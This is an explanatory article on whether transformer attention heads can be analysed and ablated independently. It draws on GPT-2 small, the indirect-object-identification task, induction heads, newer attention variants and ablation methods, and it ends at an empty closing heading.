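# Attention-head independence: can heads be analysed one at a time, and does removing one have a predictable effect?

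## What is an attention head, and what does it add to?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment of a text. Most current language models are transformers, which are neural networks made of a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads, units that copy information from some positions in the text to others. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer these networks, often study heads one at a time. They look at where a head gets its information and what it adds to the running computation, then remove it and see how the prediction changes. This works well if the heads are independent of each other. Researchers often call them independent, but the word covers several claims, some of which hold in every standard transformer by construction and some of which fail in the best-studied cases.

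Much of the evidence comes from GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers of 12 heads each, 144 in total. The model is tiny by today's standards, which is a large part of its appeal to people who study how models work internally.

### One token's route through the model

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and can take a text of up to 1,024 tokens, according to Hugging Face's documentation page, *GPT-2*. The example in this section is the last token, "to", in the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

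An embedding table supplies a vector of 768 numbers for the token, and a second table supplies a vector of the same length for its position in the text. Each position has its own residual stream, which starts as the sum of these two vectors. Layers only add to the stream, so at any depth it equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing and all the layers communicate through it. A component "reads" from the stream when it takes the vector as input and "writes" to it when it adds a vector back. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still starts from this picture. Because components only add to the stream, a late component can erase what an early one wrote only by adding its negative, which matters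 for questions about removal. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this.

Each of the 12 layers has two parts. The attention layer comes first and adds the outputs of its 12 heads. The MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) follows. It expands the vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back down to 768. Writing $x$ for the stream, one layer does this:

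$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{h=1}^{12} h(x), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

The MLP processes each position separately, and only attention moves information between positions. If the residual stream at "to" contains any information about Mary, an attention head moved it there.

After the last layer, the final layer norm rescales the stream once more. The unembedding matrix has one row of 768 numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the dot product of a token's row with the rescaled stream is that token's score, or logit. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In this text, "Mary" should get a much higher probability than "John".

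### Four steps inside a head

Each head has four weight matrices. Three of them, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, each turn a vector of 768 numbers into one of 64, which is 768 divided by the number of heads. The fourth, the head's own block of the output matrix $W_O$, turns 64 numbers back into 768. Here $i$ is the position of "to" and $x_j$ is what the head reads at position $j$.

The head first scores the positions. It computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ at "to", and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ at every position up to and including "to". (GPT-2 allows no position to look ahead.) The score of position $j$ is the dot product of query and key, scaled down by the square root of 64:

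$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{8}$$

A softmax then converts the scores into weights that are positive and sum to one:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

These weights are the head's attention pattern. They sum to one, so a head can put more weight on "Mary" only by putting less on other tokens.

In the third step, the head computes a value $v_j = W_V x_j$ at each position and takes the weighted sum $r_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, which is still 64 numbers long. Multiplying $r_i$ by the output matrix gives $W_O r_i$, a vector of 768 numbers. The model adds this vector to the residual stream at "to", and the head contributes nothing else at that position.

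Elhage and colleagues point out that the four steps fall into two separable halves. Queries and keys determine which positions the head copies from, while values and the output matrix determine what it copies and which direction of the stream it writes to. Recording the attention pattern on one run and holding it fixed on the next makes the head's output a linear function of what the head reads, which is far easier to analyse. Most of the complexity is in the pattern itself, which in later layers depends on what earlier heads wrote. When a later head uses an earlier head's output in its queries, keys or values, this is called composition.

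### Layer norm

Heads and MLPs do not take the raw stream as input. GPT-2 rescales it before each of them, and once more before the unembedding, with an operation that goes back to *Layer Normalization* (2016). For a stream vector $x$ with $d = 768$ entries:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} (x_i - \mu)^2$$

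Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are vectors learned in training, $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant (0.00001 in GPT-2) that prevents division by zero. Subtracting the mean, multiplying by $\gamma$ and adding $\beta$ don't interfere with analysing heads separately, because they are the same fixed operations on every text. The denominator does interfere, because it measures the spread of all 768 entries of the stream. Every component so far has added to those entries, so the factor that scales one head's output depends on what all the others added.

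Many newer models use RMSNorm, a simpler variant from *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) that divides by the root mean square of the entries without first subtracting the mean. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives Llama 2 as an example. RMSNorm's denominator is also computed from the whole stream, so it raises the same difficulty for the independence of heads, and "layer norm" can refer to both here.

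### The Mary and John test

Ablating a head means replacing its output with zeros, with an average, or with its output on some other text, and then running the rest of the model. Researchers need a task to measure how much this harms performance, and they most often use the sentence about Mary and John.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, named the task indirect object identification, or IOI. The text introduces two people, then repeats one of them as the giver of something, and the right continuation is the other name. They generated examples from 15 sentence templates, with first names from a list of 100. Their main score, the logit difference, is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

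There is a good reason to use a difference of logits. Softmax divides every token's exponentiated logit by the same total, so the total cancels when one compares two tokens:

$$\text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John}) = \log \frac{P(\text{Mary})}{P(\text{John})}$$

A difference of 3.56 therefore makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The score measures how strongly the model favours one name over the other, separately from whether it expects a name at all (the right name got a probability of 49% on average). So a head that raises both names' logits equally makes no direct contribution to the logit difference, however useful it is.

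Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads that work in a chain. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name is a repeat. Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that signal to the final position, where it changes the queries of three name mover heads and steers their attention away from "John". These name movers, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer and head, both counted from zero), then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name into the stream, in a direction that raises its logit. Two other heads, the negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the right answer. Eight backup name movers have little effect until someone removes the regular name movers.

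The task is narrow, with a few templates, and the full account covers a single small model, so findings about these heads are evidence about only this case until someone repeats them elsewhere. But researchers know this case unusually well and still test new methods on it, for example in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026).

### Five things "independent" can mean

Elhage and colleagues put the phrase "Attention Heads are Independent and Additive" in a heading, and later papers repeat it in looser forms. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024), for instance, has each head "contributing independently" to its layer's output. As statements about the layer's arithmetic these are correct. The trouble starts when a reader takes them to mean more. At least five claims can hide behind the word:

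1. Heads in the same layer do not read each other's outputs.
2. Their outputs add in the residual stream.
3. Their contributions add in the logits.
4. Each head does a job of its own.
5. The effects of removing heads add, so that removing two costs the sum of what each costs alone.

The claims about reading and about the residual stream follow from the architecture. All 12 heads in a layer take the same normalized stream as input and run in parallel, so no head can use the output of another head in that layer. A line of matrix algebra shows that the layer's output is the sum of the heads' outputs. Both claims would also hold in a GPT-2 with random weights, so they are not evidence about what the heads have learned to do. The remaining claims need testing.

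Additivity in the logits nearly follows from the architecture. Ferrando and colleagues write the logits as a sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the embedding. Each term is that component's output times the unembedding matrix. The sum is exact if the unembedding acts directly on the residual stream, but GPT-2 applies a final layer norm first. If the norm's scale is held at its value on a given text, the terms add up again, apart from constant bias terms, but only for that run. Removing a head changes the scale, which changes every other head's term. How much this matters is an empirical question. When Wang and colleagues compared the name movers' outputs with the unembedding vectors of the names, they left out the final norm and acknowledged that the products were not properly scaled. They reported that more careful approximations gave similar plots.

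Even when the heads' outputs add exactly, whether each head has its own job is a separate question. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers, with no MLP and no layer norm, on a symbolic version of IOI with six names. A model with one head gave each of the two names in the text a probability of about a half. A model with two heads and the same number of weights solved the task perfectly. Its first head wrote mainly in the direction of the right name plus the wrong name, and its second head mainly in the direction of the right name minus the wrong one, so the wrong name roughly cancelled when the two outputs were added. The division of labour was clear but not complete, since the second head also wrote somewhat in the first head's direction.

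Adhikari then trained the same two-head design without position embeddings. Accuracy fell to about 70%, and the two heads now attended in much the same way. The heads' outputs add exactly in both models, so a researcher cannot tell from additivity whether the heads specialise, as in the first model, or overlap, as in the second. Elhage and colleagues had noted a related problem in their own one-layer models, where a head may show no weight for a pattern because another head already handles it.

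Ablation studies rely most on the claim about removals, and IOI is a well-known case where it fails. Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, expecting to severely impair the model's performance on the task, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) later removed the name movers and their backups together, eleven heads in all. This lowered the model's margin for the right name by 1.30, from 2.57, whereas the drops from removing each head separately add up to 0.67. For a random set of eleven heads, the joint drop was roughly the sum of the individual drops.

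This claim can also fail for heads whose jobs don't overlap. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) measured 36 pairs, each made up of an S-inhibition head and one of the earlier heads that feed such heads. The S-inhibition head passes on what the earlier head supplies. In all 36 pairs, each head had less effect once the other was removed, as one would expect of two steps in the same process.

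## In what sense are the heads of one layer independent?

The usual description of an attention layer contains no sum over heads. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, joins the heads' results into one long vector and multiplies it by a single output matrix. In GPT-2 small, twelve results of 64 numbers make a vector of 768, and the output matrix has 768 rows and 768 columns. Although this matrix acts on all twelve results together, the product is still a sum of twelve terms, one per head, because each head's 64 numbers multiply only their own 64 rows of the matrix.

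### Splitting the output matrix

Each column of a matrix multiplies one entry of the vector. One can therefore cut the output matrix into twelve blocks of 64 columns, and each block will multiply only the result of its own head. With $r^h$ for the result of head $h$ and $W_O^h$ for its block, Elhage and colleagues put it like this:

$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ \vdots \\ r^{12} \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 & \cdots & W_O^{12} \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ \vdots \\ r^{12} \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^h\, r^h$$

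A tiny layer makes this concrete. Give it two heads, A and B, whose results are single numbers, and a residual stream of two numbers. A's result is 2 and B's is 3. The output matrix has the columns (1, 1) for A and (0, 2) for B:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} 2 \\ 3 \end{bmatrix} = 2\begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} + 3\begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 2 \\ 2 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 6 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 2 \\ 8 \end{bmatrix}$$

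Setting B's result to zero leaves (2, 2), so the layer's output changes by exactly (0, 6), whatever A's result is. At this point in the network, removing a head changes the output by that head's contribution. Programmers tend to prefer the stacked version only because one large multiplication runs faster than twelve small ones.

Real layers often add a bias vector too. Aditya Iyer's blog post *The Additivity of the Residual Stream* (2026) includes it in the derivation, where it appears as one extra term for the whole layer. The term belongs to no head, so zeroing all twelve heads doesn't remove it.

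The algebra requires only that the output step be linear. If the layer squared every entry after multiplying by the output matrix, the example would give (4, 64), while squaring the two contributions separately and adding them gives (4, 4) + (0, 36) = (4, 40). For the heads to be independent, they must also take the same input, and nothing between that input and the output matrix may mix one head's numbers with another's. If B used A's result to compute its own, the two outputs would still add up to the layer's output, but removing A would also change B's output. GPT-2 meets these conditions.

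The outputs of two heads can overlap in the stream even when they add exactly. In the example, both heads write to the second entry, and a component that reads this entry later gets only the sum, 8, and not the separate contributions of 2 and 6. Elhage and colleagues point out that each head handles only a small part of the stream's dimensions, so two heads can easily write to parts that don't overlap. The twelve heads of one GPT-2 layer could just about avoid overlapping too, since 12 times 64 is 768, the full width of the stream. All 144 heads in the model can't avoid it, because they would need 9,216 dimensions.

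### From the stream to the logits

As the previous section noted, the heads' outputs also add in the logits, as long as one holds the final norm's scale fixed. Write $o_h$ for the output of head $h$ at the last position, $\bar{o}_h$ for the average of its entries, $u_t$ for the unembedding row of token $t$, and $s$ for the norm's denominator as it came out on this text. The head's direct effect on the logit of $t$ is

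$$\text{DE}_h(t) = \frac{1}{s}\; u_t \cdot \big(\gamma \odot (o_h - \bar{o}_h)\big)$$

Researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution. The heads' direct effects, the matching terms for the MLPs, embeddings and biases, and the constant $u_t \cdot \beta$ add up exactly to the logit. For the Mary and John task, replacing $u_t$ with $u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}$ gives each head's share of the logit difference.

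Suppose the unembedding rows in the tiny layer are (1, 1) for "Mary" and (1, 0) for "John", and $s = 4$, ignoring the norm's other parts. Subtracting the "John" row from the "Mary" row gives (0, 1), so A contributes 2/4 = 0.5 to the logit difference and B contributes 6/4 = 1.5.

Holding $s$ fixed is a choice, and Elhage and colleagues acknowledge its drawbacks. They fold the rest of layer norm into the neighbouring weights and treat the scale as a factor that reweights the terms differently for each text. This makes terms that pass through different sets of norms hard to compare. Direct effects at one position of one text mostly avoid this problem because they all pass through the same final norm, so $s$ can't change their ranking.

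In a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP, the direct effect is all there is, because a head has no other route to the output. Leaving layer norm and position aside, Elhage and colleagues expand the whole model into a sum:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} a^h_{ij}\; W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\, t_j$$

Here $t_j$ is the token at position $j$, $W_E$ is the embedding table, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The term without a head predicts the next token from the current one alone (for example, "Obama" after "Barack"). For each earlier token it attends to, a head adds a fixed list of logit changes.

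Such a model's behaviour can be read from its weights, one head at a time. In one example, 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied, raising the probability of whatever token they attended to. The weights also explained some errors. A head that attends back to "keep" and raises the probability of both "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at" must also raise "bay" after "in" and "mind" after "at", because the current word only sets how strongly the head attends to "keep", and "keep" alone determines which words become more likely. Heads in this kind of model are about as independent as heads can be, though one may still appear to have no effect because another already does the same thing.

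In deeper models, however, direct effects can leave out entire stages of the computation even though they account for the whole logit. In the Mary and John task, the logits at "to" depend only on the stream at "to". The heads that detect the repeated name write their output at the second "John", so that output has no direct effect on the prediction. The S-inhibition heads do write at "to", but they matter because they change the name movers' queries, which doesn't count towards their direct effect either.

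### How later heads depend on earlier ones

*The Additivity of the Residual Stream* distinguishes writing to the stream from reading it. Components write by adding their outputs to the stream, but later components read the total through layer norm, softmax and the MLPs' nonlinear function. None of these functions is additive, so the effect of several outputs together is not generally the sum of their separate effects.

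Attention scores show the problem most clearly. Suppose that a head in the second layer reads a stream consisting of the embedding $e$ and a vector $u$ that earlier heads wrote. Its score for position $j$ at position $i$ is a product of two such sums. With $W_{QK}$ for $W_Q^\top W_K$, and again without layer norm and the division by 8, the product has four terms:

$$(e_i + u_i)^\top W_{QK}\, (e_j + u_j) = e_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j + u_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j + e_i^\top W_{QK}\, u_j + u_i^\top W_{QK}\, u_j$$

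The term with $u_i$ and $e_j$ is query composition, where an earlier head changed this head's query at position $i$. The S-inhibition heads affect the name movers in this way. The term with $e_i$ and $u_j$ is key composition, where an earlier head changed the key at position $j$. The term with both $u_i$ and $u_j$ exists only if earlier heads wrote at both positions, and it can't be attributed to any one of them.

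A numerical example shows how this affects removal. Suppose the later head's query and key are each 1 without the earlier heads, and one earlier head raises the query to 2 while another raises the key to 3. Together they raise the score from 1 to 6, a gain of 5. Separately they would raise it by 1 and 2, a total of only 3. The softmax then distorts the result further. The two earlier heads may well be in the same layer, where their outputs add exactly before the later head multiplies them.

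Composition through values is easier to analyse. Heads with fixed attention patterns are linear, so a chain of two acts as a single head, as *Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures* (2024) also states. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its weights are the product of their weights. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 9,504 possible chains of two, so the chains might matter together even if each has very little effect. Removing either head in a chain also removes the chain, so adding up the effects of removing each head counts the chain twice.

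MLPs make heads of the same layer interact even sooner. In GPT-2, the MLP reads the stream right after the attention layer has added its sum. Suppose a neuron outputs zero until its input exceeds 5, then outputs the excess. If one head supplies 3 and another supplies 4, the neuron outputs 2, and removing either head reduces that to zero. Some models delay this interaction. Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a reference site for recent designs, describes Cohere's Command A+ as running the attention layer in parallel with the expert networks that replace its MLP. In that design, the outputs of two heads in the same layer first enter a nonlinear function together in the next layer.

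### Induction heads

The best-known composition in transformers takes two heads. Suppose a text contains the surname "Dursley", which the model receives as "D", "urs" and "ley", and the model has just read "D" for the second time. An induction head predicts "urs". Elhage and colleagues found such heads in a two-layer model without MLPs and worked out how they operate:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At the first "urs" it copies information about "D" into the stream, so this position now carries both its own token and the one that came before.
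2. In the second layer, the induction head at the second "D" forms a query that looks for "D".
3. Its keys depend on what the previous-token head wrote. The key at "urs" therefore matches the query, and the head attends to "urs".
4. The head copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "urs".

If the current token hasn't occurred before, the induction head attends to the first token and contributes almost nothing. The mechanism only compares tokens, so it should also work on nonsense. Elhage and colleagues tested this on a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, and the heads attended where the theory predicted. They also checked the eigenvalues of the heads' we

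matrices, which tend to be positive when a matrix maps tokens to themselves. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both the part that matches tokens and the part that copies them. Elhage and colleagues consider this good evidence but not proof, since some matrices with positive eigenvalues don't copy.

Neither head makes much sense alone. At the second "D", the previous-token head's output at "urs" has no direct effect on the prediction, and someone looking only at that head's attention pattern would conclude that it tracks word order. The induction head's direct effect is large and easy to read, but its attention pattern depends on a head in another layer. Elhage and colleagues report that large models also contain many induction heads, built from the same key composition with a previous-token head.

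How common is such dependence? To find out, they compared weights. With $W_{OV}$ for $W_O W_V$, their score for key composition between an earlier head 1 and a later head 2 is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{2}\, W_{OV}^{1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{2} \rVert_F\; \lVert W_{OV}^{1} \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high when the later head reads the directions that the earlier one writes to. They subtracted the value expected from random matrices and applied analogous formulas to queries and values. At first only key composition with a single first-layer head stood out, and most heads seemed to take part in no composition at all.

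A bug in that plot made the heads look more separate than they were. The corrected version shows more composition, mainly because two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens, but the general picture still holds. The score is also limited because it compares weights without running any text. It measures how well one head could read another's output, which may differ from how much that reading matters in practice.

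### Testing paths through two heads

A weight score could also miss virtual heads that are weak one by one and strong in total. To check for this, Elhage and colleagues removed all of them at once. A virtual head is a term in an equation and has no output of its own to delete, so they ran the model several times and reused stored outputs:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
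2. Run it again with those patterns forced. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the stream in its place. The loss (the model's average prediction error) now shows how well the embeddings do without any heads.
3. Run it again with the same patterns. Add the outputs from step 2 to the stream and save the new ones. Every output that enters the stream now comes from a head that read only embeddings, so the loss includes single heads but no chains.
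4. Run it once more and add the outputs from step 3. Second-layer heads computed these from a stream that contained the first layer's work, so chains of two heads are back. In a two-layer model this restores the full computation.

The drop in loss from step 2 to step 3 measures the contribution of single heads. The drop from step 3 to step 4, which was small, measures what chains of heads add. Splitting the single heads' contribution by layer pointed to the second layer as the one to study. For this model, Elhage and colleagues therefore recommend studying the individual heads and the embeddings' direct path, and leaving virtual heads aside.

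The test takes the attention patterns from the normal run and forces them in every later run, so the patterns already reflect whatever earlier heads did to queries and keys. It therefore can't show that heads work alone. In step 3, the induction heads get full credit as single heads, even though their patterns exist only because of the previous-token head. Elhage and colleagues say that the result covers only value composition, and that variants of the procedure could isolate query and key composition.

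The loss is also an average over text, so a chain that matters a great deal in rare passages would barely affect it. The experiment covered only one model, which had two layers and no MLPs. Elhage and colleagues speculate that virtual heads matter much more in larger models, where there are far more of them.

### Mixed heads, shared keys and gates

Everything so far assumes the attention layer of GPT-2, and newer models have changed it. Shazeer, Lan and colleagues (2020), in *Talking-Heads Attention*, broke the separation between heads on purpose. Their layer computes scores as usual, but a learned matrix $P$ mixes the scores of all heads before the softmax, and another, $R$, mixes the attention weights after it:

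$$\tilde{s}^{\,h}_{ij} = \sum_g P_{gh}\, s^{\,g}_{ij}, \qquad a^h_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\big(\tilde{s}^{\,h}_{ij}\big), \qquad \tilde{a}^{\,k}_{ij} = \sum_h R_{hk}\, a^h_{ij}$$

The final step still adds one term for each set of values, so the identity for the output matrix holds. But removing one head's queries and keys changes the attention patterns of the other heads.

Whether the heads of a talking-heads layer are independent depends on what counts as a head. Shazeer and colleagues show in the same paper that standard and talking-heads attention are both special cases of a more general function, in which each softmax has its own scoring matrix and output matrix. If each softmax counts as a head, a talking-heads layer is again a sum of terms that depend only on the common input.

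In a 12-head model trained to fill in missing stretches of text, the mixing lowered the logarithm of perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 1.678 to 1.641. It also added 288 parameters per attention layer and increased the time per training step from 0.15 to 0.18 seconds.

Later designs also link the heads of a layer. *Knocking-Heads Attention* (2025) adds transformations that all heads share, and initialises them as diagonal matrices so that the heads start training isolated and can develop links later. *Interleaved Head Attention* (2026) builds "pseudo-heads" whose queries, keys and values are learned combinations of those from all the original heads. In such a model, zeroing one original head's values changes what many pseudo-heads copy.

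Grouped-query attention is far more common. Several heads keep their own queries but share one set of keys and values, which saves memory because the model stores keys and values for every token it has read. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the report on a small open model from Meta, lists 32 query heads and 2 key-value heads per layer, so 16 heads share each set. Every query head still has its own attention pattern and its own block of the output matrix. *PeekKV* (2026) writes out the sum for this design and notes that it is exact.

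One can therefore remove a single query head in such a model just as in GPT-2. But an edit to keys or values affects every head that shares them, so zeroing one set of values in Muse Glimmer disables 16 heads at once. Heads in a group also copy from the same value vectors, so they can differ only in their attention patterns and in how their output blocks transform what they copy.

Gates are the other widespread addition. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 variants and got the best results from multiplying each head's result by numbers between 0 and 1 just before the output matrix. The layer's output becomes

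$$\sum_h W_O^h \big(g^h(x_i) \odot r^h_i\big), \qquad g^h(x_i) = \text{sigmoid}(W_g^h x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the same normalized stream vector that the heads read at that position. The gate can be one number for the whole head or one for each of its entries. In their models with 15 billion parameters, the entry-by-entry gate lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761. A single number per head did almost as well, at 5.792. Sharing one gate across all heads helped less, which suggests that being able to turn heads down separately is part of the benefit.

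No head's gate depends on another head's result, so the layer's output is still exactly the sum of the heads' gated outputs. If the gates in the tiny layer are 0.5 for A and 1 for B, the output is (1, 1) + (0, 6) = (1, 7). *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the same kind of gate, similarly describes it as controlling only how strongly each head contributes.

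Gates complicate the analysis across layers. They depend on the residual stream through a nonlinear function, so an earlier head can influence a later one by opening or closing its gate, as well as by changing its queries, keys and values. Freezing the attention patterns makes a gated head linear in its input only if the gates are frozen too. Anyone repeating the test of Elhage and colleagues on a gated model would therefore have to record both the attention patterns and the gate values.

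Raschka keeps a tally of which designs are in use. His *Attention Mechanism Distribution* covers 138 model cards from the gallery, and its categories can overlap:

| Design | Cards | Exact sum over heads? |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query attention and close relatives | 96 | Yes |
| Multi-head latent attention | 36 | Yes, in the basic design |
| Classic multi-head attention | 4 | Yes |
| Differential attention with noise heads | 1 | Yes, over signal heads |

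In multi-head latent attention, the heads build their keys and values from one shared compressed vector, but each head still produces its own result. The four cards with classic attention include GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. *HydraHead* (2026) also describes grouped-query attention as the predominant choice in modern models. The tally has no row for talking-heads attention. It counts cards rather than users and over-represents models with published designs, so it provides little evidence about closed models.

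Gates appear throughout the gallery's 2026 entries, including Muse Glimmer and the much larger Kimi K3. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports one gate per head.

In differential attention, a rare design, each "signal" head subtracts a weighted copy of a "noise" head's output from its own. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a version that gates these differences and passes them through one linear output matrix, so the signal heads' contributions add exactly. The noise heads have no block of their own in that matrix. Olala v1.0 Mini, another model in the gallery, has 36 signal heads and 12 noise heads. If the design divides the signal heads evenly among the noise heads, removing one noise head would change three signal heads' contributions.

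Some recent models alter the sum of the heads' outputs after the output matrix. Muse Glimmer, for example, normalizes the layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, which makes each head's contribution depend on the size of the others. Many recent models also replace most of their attention layers with other mechanisms. Kimi K3 has 24 layers of gated latent attention and 69 recurrent layers, so a study of its softmax attention heads would cover about a quarter of the layers that move information between positions. GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek's V4 models keep several parallel residual streams and mix them as they go. The outputs of a layer's heads can still add up exactly in such a model, but they are no longer added to a single stream.

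## How is a head removed, and what does each method measure?

A head adds one term to its layer's output, so the obvious way to remove it is to delete that term and run the rest of the model as usual. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) does this by setting the head's 64 numbers to zero at every token position, just before they reach the output matrix. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) masks the head's block of the output matrix, which has the same result.

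GPT-2's attention layer returns 768 numbers, each of which can contain something from all twelve heads because the output matrix has already mixed them. Zeroing the first 64 numbers to remove head 0, or the next 64 to remove head 1, is therefore wrong, because it removes a piece of every head and leaves most of the target head's output in place.

The tiny layer from the previous section shows the difference between removing a head and zeroing an output channel. Head A writes (2, 2) and head B writes (0, 6), so the layer's output is (2, 8). Removing A leaves (0, 6), while zeroing the first channel leaves (0, 8), which still contains A's contribution to the second entry. Zeroing the second channel to remove B leaves (2, 0) instead of the correct (2, 2).

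Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake while auditing existing code and measured its effect on the results. In the copying task used for the test, GPT-2 small reads four common words and a full stop, then the first three words again, and should continue with the fourth. Huang removed each of the 144 heads both ways and recorded how far the log-probability of the right word fell. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with six layers, gave a correlation of 0.001 and again no overlap.

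The faulty version runs without errors and produces a plausible-looking ranking, so the mistake is easy to miss. Huang's code therefore includes tests that check that the ablation zeroes all the requested inputs to the output matrix and no others. It is unknown how many published results contain the error.

### What to put in the head's place

Deleting a head's term amounts to replacing its result with zeros, and zeros are only one possible replacement. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits the head's result on a text $x$ into its average over a set of reference texts and its deviation from that average:

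$$r(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Zero ablation removes both the head's mean output, $\mu$, and the part that varies from text to text, $\delta(x)$. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with $\mu$, so it removes only $\delta(x)$. Resample ablation uses the head's output on another text, $x'$, which replaces $\delta(x)$ with $\delta(x')$.

Suppose B's result in the tiny layer is 3 on the current text, and 2 and 1 on two others, for an average of 2. B normally writes (0, 6) on the current text. Zero ablation replaces this with (0, 0), mean ablation with (0, 4), and resampling from the third text with (0, 2).

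Zero ablation tests whether the model needs any output from the head. Mean ablation tests whether it needs the information that distinguishes this text from the others. Resampling tests what happens when the rest of the model gets information from the wrong text.

Wang and colleagues tried zero ablation on the Mary and John task and got noisy results. They suspect that later components rely on a head's average output as if it were a fixed bias, so that zeroing the head also removes this bias, which is unrelated to the names. They switched to mean ablation and averaged over sentences with three different names. In the task's own sentences one name occurs twice, so an average over those would preserve the information that a name repeats, which some of the heads detect. They also averaged only over sentences from the same template, because the word at a given position can be a verb in one template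 and a name in another.

An average can also leak information about a text when too few texts contribute to it. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, computed averages separately for each position over 20,000 texts of varying length. At the last position of the longest text, the average would come from that text alone and so identify it, so they pooled the late positions. They also left the start-of-text position untouched when zeroing a head, because its content is the same for every text and heads often attend to it when no other position is relevant.

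These methods differ in how far they take the model from its normal states. In training, the model almost certainly never received a vector of zeros from that head. An average may also match no real output, though it is usually less extreme. A resampled output is real, but it comes from a different text than the other components' outputs. Each replacement also changes the scale of the layer norms that follow.

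Li and Janson argue that almost any replacement for a head's output creates a combination the model has never seen, because the parts of a network nearly determine each other. They find it more useful to ask why performance falls. One cause is deletion, where the model loses information it needed. The other, which they call spoofing, is that the replacement supplies misleading information, so the model treats the text as a different one or ends up in an incoherent state.

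Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs and two labels, which depends entirely on one component to tell the inputs apart. Deleting the component's information should leave the model undecided, with a probability of 0.5 for each label and a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Inserting the component's output for the other input makes the model certain of the wrong label, so the loss is infinite. This second loss is a badly inflated measure of how much the component's information was worth.

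### Optimal ablation

To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson look for the constant that does the least damage. With $M(x)$ for the model's normal prediction and $M(x, a)$ for its prediction when the component's output is $a$, the constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M(x, a),\, M(x)\big)$$

where $L$ measures how far the ablated prediction is from the normal one. A constant contains no information about the particular text, so the deletion is complete. Zero and mean ablation also use constants, so neither can do better than $a^*$. Resampling can't either. When the replacement comes from an independently chosen text, its expected loss is an average of the losses for fixed replacements, and an average can't be lower than the best of them. Any extra damage from these methods must therefore be spoofing.

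No formula gives $a^*$, so researchers have to search for it. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) starts from the mean and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on separate examples no longer improves. Every component needs its own search, so this takes much more computation than inserting zeros. The search may also miss the true optimum, and Li and Janson concede that even the best constant may pass slightly misleading information to the rest of the model.

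Optimal ablation gives the smallest loss one can attribute to the missing information, so it suits measuring how much a head's information helps on a task. It is less suitable for predicting what happens if the head stops working, because nothing would then replace the head's output with the fitted constant.

### Do the methods agree?

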